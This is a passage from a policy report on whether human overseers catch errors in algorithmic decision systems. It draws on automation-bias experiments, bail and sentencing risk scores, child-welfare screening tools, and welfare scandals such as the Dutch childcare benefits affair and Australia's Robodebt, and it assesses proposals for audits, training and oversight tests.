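
The finding also matters for data governance, because companies often have an AI suggest labels for training data and pay people to check them. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who label data unaided tend to make random mistakes, while those who correct a machine's suggestions make more systematic ones. A company that shifts spending from overseeing decisions to checking labels may therefore face the same human weakness at an earlier stage, where it can affect every later decision.

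Participants' attitudes to AI also predicted their performance, better than age, sex or other demographic facts did. Beck and colleagues had asked about these attitudes a week before the task, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Sceptics found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who liked automation accepted too much of the AI's output. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may simply have been more careful people. With a very accurate model, scepticism could also do harm by leading people to overturn more correct outputs.

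The evidence that explanations help people trust an AI only when they should is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people performed with it. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 clinical studies, which found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones.

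Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI. They had only ten seconds for each of half the images, and on those they moved on average 54% of the way from their own estimate towards the AI's, compared with 48% without the countdown. They gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 19 times out of 280 in both conditions, but the resulting estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

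Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about the effect of time pressure, and that some found people rely on automation less when time is short. A countdown differs from the usual pressure at work, which comes from a long queue of cases. An officer with two hundred files to finish by five o'clock can save time by agreeing with the model, but a pathologist in the experiment who agreed with the AI still had to wait for the next image and do the same task again.

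People may be more likely to miss errors when a system rarely makes them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people were more likely to make errors of automation bias with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has confirmed 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. To get usable results from a short session, researchers show participants advice that is wrong unusually often. The AI was wrong in about four of every ten of the easier trials in the aircraft experiment, and in 27% of cases in the bird experiment. An officer whose model errs in 5% of cases, or 1%, has to stay alert for much longer between errors. If vigilance declines as errors become rarer, the laboratory figures overstate how well human oversight works.

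### Trained staff and real stakes

Experienced staff might take more care with real people's loans or diagnoses than volunteers do with an online task, and some of the evidence supports this. In the pathology study, experts with more years in the job relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. The cadets' lower rate of commission errors also fits this.

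But experience isn't a reliable safeguard. The pathologists were specialists doing routine work, and they still gave up 38 correct judgements. The review of clinical studies described by Vanderbilt University found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than less experienced ones, though the studies' results conflicted. This would make sense if experts have less to learn from the AI and follow it less.

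Many of the Joint Research Centre's participants also had experience. More than 40% had worked in their field for over five years, and over half used decision support software often or very often. But in the experiment they had to guess how strangers would behave in a game, which is outside a banker's expertise. Some of them said in interviews that they least trusted the AI's grades for soft qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview.

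Higher stakes might make people more careful, but the experiments don't test this well. The Joint Research Centre's participants earned about four to six euros, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy and found no consistent effect. But a few extra dollars don't simulate the risk of a misdiagnosis or a lawsuit well, so this result is weak evidence of how people would respond to those risks.

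Stakes at work can also discourage people from overriding a model. In interviews with 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. No manager was watching in the experiment. A real loan officer may have to explain a loss caused by overriding the model, but can blame the software for a loss caused by following it. That officer may therefore follow the model far more than 55% of the time, passing on more of both its good advice and its discrimination.

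The experiments also leave out real overseers' ability to gather information that the AI did not have. The Joint Research Centre's professionals saw the same facts about each applicant as the generic AI, and the pathologists saw the same images as their AI. Neither group could ask for a missing document or telephone anyone. None of these studies measured how often a phone call improves a decision, for example by revealing that an applicant had been in hospital.

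## Human oversight in courts, welfare offices and child protection

How often officials override algorithms in real cases, and whether this helps, has varied greatly between workplaces.

### Risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant may go home before trial and whether they must first pay bail. In many courts the judge sees a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, but can override it.

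In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider pretrial risk scores. The law presumed that defendants with low or moderate scores would be released without paying bail, but judges could override this presumption if they gave a reason. Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the law changed the bail judges set but only slightly increased the number of people released. Judges overrode the presumption more often than not, and over time they returned to their previous practices. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases.

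The recommendations still had some influence on judges. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright's results fit the idea that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the official advice was to release.

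In Virginia, judges saw risk scores when they sentenced people for serious crimes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that a defendant's age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient sentences than the advice implied, while Black defendants tended to get harsher ones. The judges' freedom to depart from the advice allowed them to consider a defendant's circumstances, but it may also have allowed prejudice to affect sentences.

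### Two trials that hid the score from some judges

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used in dozens of US jurisdictions, is a score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. Local rules turn the score into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw the PSA only in cases selected at random. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a similar trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges in both trials could reject the recommendation.

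The researchers knew what the PSA recommended even when the judge did not, so they could see how often the two would have agreed anyway:

| Decisions that matched the advice | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Utah | 42.3% | 48.3% |

Showing judges the advice of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) raised their agreement with it by about six percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. Judges who saw the advice departed from it in about a quarter of cases in Dane County and about half in Utah. An inspector who had only these override rates would wrongly conclude that the PSA had much more influence in Dane County, where most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

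An override rate is weak evidence of how well oversight works. If a lender's officers override 2% of a model's recommendations, the model may be excellent or the officers may be passive. The lender could find out by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of files. If officers disagree with the model in 2% of those files too, they are probably also exercising their own judgement when they see the recommendation. If they disagree in 20%, seeing the recommendation is changing many of their decisions, though possibly for the better.

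To find out whether decisions improve, researchers also need outcomes, which they can often observe for only some decisions. If a judge sets bail that a defendant can't pay, nobody learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and lenders face it with the applicants they refuse.

Randomisation gets around part of the problem. Suppose that *H* of every 1,000 defendants would commit no crime if released without bail. Nobody knows *H*, but it should be about the same whether or not the judge sees the score. With invented numbers, the calculation per 1,000 cases is:

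| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 150 | 140 |
| Released, did not offend | 600 | 590 |
| Needless bail | *H* − 600 | *H* − 590 |
| Total errors | *H* − 450 | *H* − 450 |

The total number of errors is unknown, but the difference between the columns is zero for any value of *H*. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real cases and found that seeing the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

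That result concerns whether the score helped the judge. Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is more relevant to oversight, and the judge did better. Following the PSA automatically would have led to significantly more errors in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model would have done worse than the judge, though models have improved considerably since 2024. The trial is good evidence that oversight can prevent needless bail, but Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that it evaluated only one judge.

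In Utah, judges were often harsher than the PSA recommended. When it recommended release without bail, judges required cash bail in 72% of cases if they had seen the recommendation and 80% if they had not. Overall, showing judges the score reduced the share of defendants who had to pay cash bail from about 82% to 76%. Combining the rearrest rates Imai and colleagues report for each type of decision gives a two-year rearrest rate of about 16% without the score and 17% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Showing the score therefore spared some people cash bail without a clear increase in rearrests, even though judges rejected most of the release recommendations.

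Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores for estimating what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that. Some people would commit a crime either way, and bail might make others more likely to offend, for example if it leads them to lose a job. If a judge overrides an accurate score because bail would do no good, a simple count of correct predictions would wrongly record a mistake.

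### The minority of judges who beat the algorithm

Evidence from a larger group of judges is less favourable to oversight. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges could override the city's algorithm for any reason. They did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% where it recommended detention, or 18% overall.

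A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. But judges had detained some people whom the algorithm would have released, and the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if free. Without that estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

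Their solution relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with low scores, and 12% of those released misbehave. Another judge releases 90%, and 13% misbehave. Since both judges handle similar defendants, the trend suggests that about 14% would misbehave if a judge released everyone with a low score. Repeating this for different score limits shows how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

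By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

The better judges were about as experienced as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, so a court could not have identified them by seniority or override rate. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seemed to make better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges paid too much attention to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk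 defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. A court would therefore struggle to exempt only the best 10% of its judges from following the algorithm, and a lender with six loan officers would find it even harder to identify its best.

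Several differences might explain the apparent conflict with the Dane County results. The city used a different score, developed for local defendants, and Angelova and colleagues compared the judges and the algorithm at equal release rates. In Dane County, the PSA did worse than the judge partly because its recommendations were harsher. A more lenient cutoff might have narrowed the gap without improving its predictions.

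Outside pressure can also make judges follow an algorithm's advice more or less often without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three researchers found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, concludes from interviews in four large US courts that judges use risk scores strategically to deal with conflicting institutional pressures.

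Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that algorithms have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far, and that judges override them often. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found slightly less imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges rely too much on algorithms, and they think this should calm fears of automation bias. Their finding may not apply to other officials, because judges are used to defending their own decisions, while a junior clerk may have to justify every override to a supervisor.

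### Allegheny County's child abuse hotline

The best evidence that staff can correct an algorithm comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, the county must decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20, to help them decide. The first version predicted whether the child would be reported again or placed in foster care within two years.

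A call screener gathers information and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. The tool marked reports with the highest predicted risk of foster care as "mandatory" investigations, but staff could skip the investigation if a supervisor approved.

For a time, the tool showed staff some wrong scores because a fault in its database queries turned certain facts about families into zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. The fault allowed a comparison that researchers could not ethically have arranged as an experiment with real children.

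Staff often compensated for errors in the scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited these families seem to have agreed, since they opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores but for only 15% of the others in that range. These figures cover only the families staff chose to investigate, so they don't measure how many children in danger the staff missed.

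Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode 34% of all the "mandatory" flags they saw and 43% of those caused by the fault, which is only a little better than overriding at random. Some overrides of correct flags may have been justified, because the decision to investigate depended on more than the score. For example, another team might recently have visited the family.

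De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did so well. They could look up the correct records that the tool had misread. They had heard or read the caller's allegation, which the model didn't use. They had also learned to assess a family's file before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may never learn to do this without one.

Data governance could also have helped in this case, since checks on the live data could have caught the fault before it affected any family. Staff corrected individual results, but they may not have realised that the software was broken, and their screens did not list the tool's inputs, which might have revealed the zeros. Similarly, a loan officer who knows an applicant's income may reject an odd score while the same fault keeps distorting scores for applicants whom nobody looks at closely.

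### Racial gaps and what the staff knew

Hotline staff also made less unequal decisions than the tool would have made alone. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report with a score of 15 or more. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, corrected the figures:

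| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The staff kept the gap between Black and white children much smaller than automation would have, but it was almost as large as before the tool was introduced. Automation would also have led to more investigations overall. A stricter automated policy would have narrowed the gap, though probably not to the staff's level. Even the "mandatory" flag applied to 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, since children in one group may be in danger more often.

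The correction reversed another result. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but in the new data it was 2 points less accurate. Some children had appeared under several identity numbers, and the two versions also excluded different reports. Stapleton and colleagues now think the data can't settle which was more accurate. Measuring whether oversight works therefore also depends on data governance.

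The model's accuracy was measured by how well it predicted new reports and foster placements, which staff themselves influence. Hotline workers also had to decide whether an allegation called for a visit now, whereas the model predicted what might happen over two years. A parent with an old conviction and many contacts with public services may get a high score even if the caller describes nothing dangerous. One worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) considered a prison term ten years earlier irrelevant to the family's present situation, and looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs.

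Staff may have unintentionally reduced the racial gap by discounting old records. If police and welfare agencies have watched Black families more closely in the past, those families will have longer files for the same behaviour. The staff's method resembles good data governance, because they asked what a record meant before relying on it. But the method depends on the individual worker, and another could treat the same conviction as decisive.

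### Fewer injured children in a randomised trial

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers, led by a supervisor, decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. They were free to ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

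The researchers used hospital records from across the state to measure outcomes for children whether or not anyone had investigated their families, so they relied much less on the agency's own records than the Allegheny studies did. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases were handled by teams with access to the score. The teams had not investigated more families overall, so they had apparently made better choices about which families to investigate.

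They did not do this by following the score, since children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the tool saved them the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. A family with a long record may already be getting help, while a new partner with a history of violence may make a visit urgent. The score measured danger, but the teams could also consider whether a visit would reduce it.

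Access to the tool also reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm to them. Only 4% of the children in the sample were Black, so this finding is less certain.

The trial compared teams that had the tool with teams that did not. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, which would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead simulated what automatic decisions would have achieved, and concluded that people with the algorithm probably did better than either alone. The trial therefore provides direct evidence that an algorithm can help people, but the claim that people improve on the algorithm rests on the simulation.

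These teams had information that the tool lacked, discussed each case with colleagues and could disagree without penalty. Many overseers don't have these advantages. A loan officer with 18 seconds per file and no contact with the applicant, for example, has none of them.

### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

Clerks in Polish job centres had much less room for judgement. From 2014, they asked each unemployed person a set of questions and entered the answers into a computer. The software awarded points and assigned the person to one of three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. People in the third profile, supposedly the furthest from finding work, were eligible for very little of the usual support.

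Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The software may have been nearly always right, but clerks also had little time per person, some feared trouble with their supervisors, and many regarded the computer's result as objective. Nobody hid the profile from a random sample of clerks to see what they would have chosen without it. The official count may also have missed some disagreement, since a clerk who disliked a likely result could rephrase a question or record a different answer before the software calculated the profile.

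Better data could have made the answers more accurate, but it would not have justified the policy choice to give the least help to people with the greatest difficulties. Meaningful review might have corrected individual profiles if clerks had had the time and their managers' support. A ruling by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal led the government to abolish the system in 2019. The Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that the rules on what data job centres collected for profiling belonged in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation.

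### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out applications for childcare benefit that might contain mistakes or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores, but they did not know why the model had selected a family, so they had little basis for questioning its choice.

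Thousands of parents had to repay large sums, often tens of thousands of euros, and many were wrongly treated as fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

Strict data rules would have stopped some of this. Reviewers of the model's inputs should have asked why nationality was among them, and testers could have checked the results for proxies after it was removed. But the model did not determine how much parents had to repay, and even a perfectly fair one would have left two of the authority's practices in place. Under its strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, a parent who could not prove payment of a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. Officials also stopped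 payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that had arranged the childcare.

Better human review would have helped only if officials had been allowed to reduce a disproportionate demand. An official who correctly found that a parent had underpaid by €100 would still have applied the rule that cost the family €10,000. In 2017 one of the authority's legal advisers wrote that it had treated a group of parents improperly and should compensate them, but managers did not act on the advice. Requiring data governance or human oversight would not have stopped the whole scandal unless the law and the authority's enforcement of it had also changed.

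### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, which Australia's government introduced in stages from 2015, compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their annual income according to the tax office. It did not involve machine learning. Where the two figures seemed not to match, the person was asked to explain the difference. If the person gave no satisfactory answer, the scheme could spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

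Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. They correctly reported no income while on benefits. Their annual income was A$26,000, so the average was A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

The tax figures were accurate, but the scheme wrongly used an annual total as a measure of fortnightly income, much as the American hospital software used the cost of care as a measure of need. A duty to state what the data are supposed to measure would have exposed this error immediately. But government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful, and the scheme went ahead anyway, so a data rule would have needed an outside body with the power to stop it.

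Real human review would probably have prevented most of the false debts, as it had before automation. Staff used to check discrepancies and could ask an employer for payslips. They could handle about 20,000 cases a year this way, whereas the automated scheme could start about that many in a week. The savings came largely from cutting this work and leaving people to find their own payslips, which were sometimes years old.

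Some people appealed, and from 2017 members of an independent tribunal ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt, but they had no power to stop the software from repeating the error. The department did not challenge these rulings in court, where a loss would have set a public precedent. It dropped the individual debts and kept using the method until 2019. By then it had claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and criticized the department's handling of the tribunal's decisions.

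## Proposals to repair human oversight, and reasons to keep it

Most governments that require officials to supervise algorithms have not checked whether officials can do it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone. The others rely on officials' discretion or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

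Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they are bad at judging when a prediction is wrong and tend to override predictions they should have accepted. Green mentions the Allegheny County hotline as an exception, and the trial in which social workers with a risk score prevented injuries came later. Green also concludes that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable.

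The main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that changes no sentences is pointless, and that if it does change some, the court should have examined its quality instead of trusting judges to correct it. This argument is a little too simple, since a score may change other sentences without having changed this one. But the court was worried about the tool's errors and did rely on judges to correct them.

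### Institutional oversight

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
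| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

Where people mainly decide, an algorithm could assist them only if research showed that it helps. The agency would test this in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the kind of staff it employs, and would keep monitoring after launch. It would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the council's consent.

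A data-first policy concentrates on whether the records are good enough, which Green considers only one part of trustworthiness. An algorithm trained on perfect records could still be rejected because the decision needs discretion, staff use the algorithm badly, or the public doesn't want it. Poland's profiling of unemployed people might have failed on all three grounds even if all the answers clerks typed in had been accurate.

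The proposal covers only government agencies, so it would not apply to a private lender. Public approval also does not guarantee fairness, because a council can approve a popular system that treats a minority badly.

### Training, sequence and test errors

Green expects better training and design to help somewhat but not solve the problem. Organisations usually install a system because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

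One common proposal is to train overseers on cases that the system got wrong. The EDPS's TechDispatch recommends this based on an experiment in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with software that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced failures of the alarm, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced failures later overlooked fewer of the problems the software missed, but they were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

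Perhaps they learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail. In that case, a lender would have to train its officers on both bad loans the model recommended and good applicants it rejected. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect on wrong diagnoses.

Other evidence on training is discouraging. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success from exposing people to failures, teaching them about the bias or prompting them to verify. But training may reduce errors without preventing them all. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, cites a flight simulation in which people did better after learning about automation bias and being encouraged to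 check the system.

Giving people feedback on their past decisions looks more promising than explaining the algorithm to them. Walter and two colleagues ran an online experiment with a biased algorithm, described in *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023). An explanation of the algorithm helped more participants spot the bias but didn't improve their average decision. Feedback helped more of them spot the bias and also improved their average decision.

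Overseers could also decide for themselves before they see an AI's advice, because the advice can influence even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These gaps reflect both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, shows the harm separately. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw none.

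Hiding the advice completely would lose its benefits. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right and did not significantly change it where the model was wrong.

If overseers decide first and see the advice afterwards, they may get the benefit with less of the harm. Green cites experiments in which this order helped. The protection is incomplete, since some participants in the aircraft recognition experiment switched to a wrong answer even though they had answered before seeing the AI's. A lender could compare each officer's first and final answers and count how often officers abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the model's advice. This order would, however, require officers to assess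 every file in full.

The form of a model's advice also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on a model's judgement when they saw it with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence. Showing them two contrasting judgements seemed to reduce this overreliance. A lender could therefore show its officers both the best case for granting a loan and the best case for refusing it.

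Planting errors can keep overseers alert and measure how well they perform. Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar exercises for people who work with AI advice.

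Such a test also needs files with correct recommendations, because an officer who reverses everything will catch every planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of AI use in general. In the earlier example of a model that was wrong in 5% of cases, review reduced errors only if the officer reversed fewer than 1.6% of the correct recommendations. To be 95% confident that an officer meets this standard, the lender would need about 190 files with recommendations known to be correct, and the officer would have to reverse none of them. Twenty files would be enough to identify a very poor officer, but too few to show that an officer meets the standard.

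Planting errors also makes errors more common. If the model makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 files and the lender plants 20 more, officers see three times as many as before. They may become more vigilant, but the lender can't assume this will last once the drills stop. The lender also can't plant kinds of error it hasn't thought of.

### Audits, workload and freedom to disagree

When there are too many decisions to check individually, auditors can review a sample. TechDispatch warns that the review happens after the decisions have taken effect and doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and using the findings to improve the system and the training of its overseers.

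Auditors can examine the overseers too. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. As with the American judges, this figure doesn't show how often the officers would have made the same assessment without the recommendation. An auditor could find out by hiding the score from some of them.

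Adding a second overseer does not reliably reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* cites a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone, and Parasuraman and Manzey also found it in teams. TechDispatch describes a version in which two people judge at the same time without knowing each other's decision. This prevents them from copying each other, though both may still defer to the machine.

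The case for limiting workload is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The pathologists relied more on the AI when rushed, though they didn't abandon correct judgements more often. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A fixed number of minutes per file would therefore be a crude rule. An officer with a thick file may need an hour, while one who sees only a score can't make good use of twenty minutes.

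Staff are unlikely to use their authority to override a system if they expect to be punished for it. TechDispatch says that overseers must not fear consequences, stated or implied, for doing so. Fear may help explain why the Polish clerks rarely changed a profile, since some were afraid of their supervisors, but nobody has separated its effect from that of time pressure or trust in the computer.

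However, removing all consequences could increase automation bias. *Check the box!* cites research in which people showed less of it when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A lender should therefore judge officers by how their decisions turn out, whether or not they followed the model. If the lender requires written reasons for overrides, it could also require them for a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing with the model is not always easier.

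### Proof that oversight works

Before the AI Act was adopted, Walter proposed that it require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. In its simplest form, the test would compare outcomes under oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. If people failed to prevent harm or made it worse, the law would limit or prohibit their involvement. The adopted Act does not require this test.

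Green explicitly rejects simply removing oversight, although Walter describes Green as wanting to abandon it. They differ more on what should happen after a failed test. Walter would stop relying on the human overseers, which leaves open whether the system may run without them. Green would usually stop using the algorithm, except where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

A passed test can also be misleading if the system is very inaccurate. According to Green, Detroit's police chief admitted that the city's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose officers reject 30% of its wrong matches and 5% of its right ones. Out of 100 matches, they reduce the wrong ones from 96 to about 67, so their oversight helps. But about 19 of every 20 matches they confirm are still wrong. A law that requires proof that oversight helps therefore also needs a limit on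 the errors that remain.

TechDispatch describes the legal scholar Johann Laux's broader approach, "institutionalised distrust". Organisations would assume that overseers can fail or have bad motives. They would limit auditors' terms, involve several people in decisions, publish test results and let people challenge the arrangements in court. Laux accepts that this would not make AI systems free of risk.

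In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for designing oversight, which came out of a week-long seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divide it into three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, developers and others look for patterns over many cases and change the system or how people work with it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

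The branch that recorded repayments as defaults shows why the division is useful. A loan officer might correct one strange refusal, but someone with access to all the files must find the pattern and repair the labels. Gaube and colleagues count retraining and changes to the supply of data among the possible interventions, so overseeing a system at this level includes governing its data.

They also list what overseers need. The relevant information must be available, and overseers must notice it and interpret it correctly. Overseers then need the authority and skill to intervene, and a feasible way to do so. Oversight can fail at any of these points, so a lender may waste the money it spends on training overseers if its screens hide the model's inputs.

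The group turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two overseers might each leave the checking to the other. This is evidence that the template can expose gaps on paper, but the group did not measure whether it reduces harm. The group lists testing oversight among the unsolved problems and warns that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

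### Dignity, a hearing and exceptions

Some arguments for human oversight, such as the appeal to dignity, don't depend on whether overseers catch errors. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. A court or lender might owe someone human attention even if it doesn't change the result.

This argument supports human oversight only if the reviewer pays attention to each case. An officer who confirms two hundred refusals an hour shows applicants no more respect than software does. The argument is also stronger for a prison sentence than for a phone contract. Human decisions can be degrading too, so an applicant who expects prejudice at the local branch may reasonably prefer the model.

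People may also deserve a chance to be heard before or after a decision that harms them. Someone who can make their case and get an answer is treated as a participant, even if they lose. But as Green points out, a right to request review burdens people who have already been harmed, and many lack the knowledge or means to use it. The person hearing them must also have enough power, which the tribunal members in the Robodebt cases lacked.

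A hearing doesn't require a person to check every decision in advance. A lender could automate its decisions and spend the money it saves on a good appeals process, with officers who have time to call applicants. The right to be heard is therefore a stronger reason for review on demand than for routine sign-off.

No dataset can contain every circumstance that matters. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, imagine a student who keeps doing badly in exams. An automated grader would only record the low marks, but a teacher who talks to the student can learn about an undiagnosed disability or the need to care for siblings at home, and then extend deadlines or arrange support.

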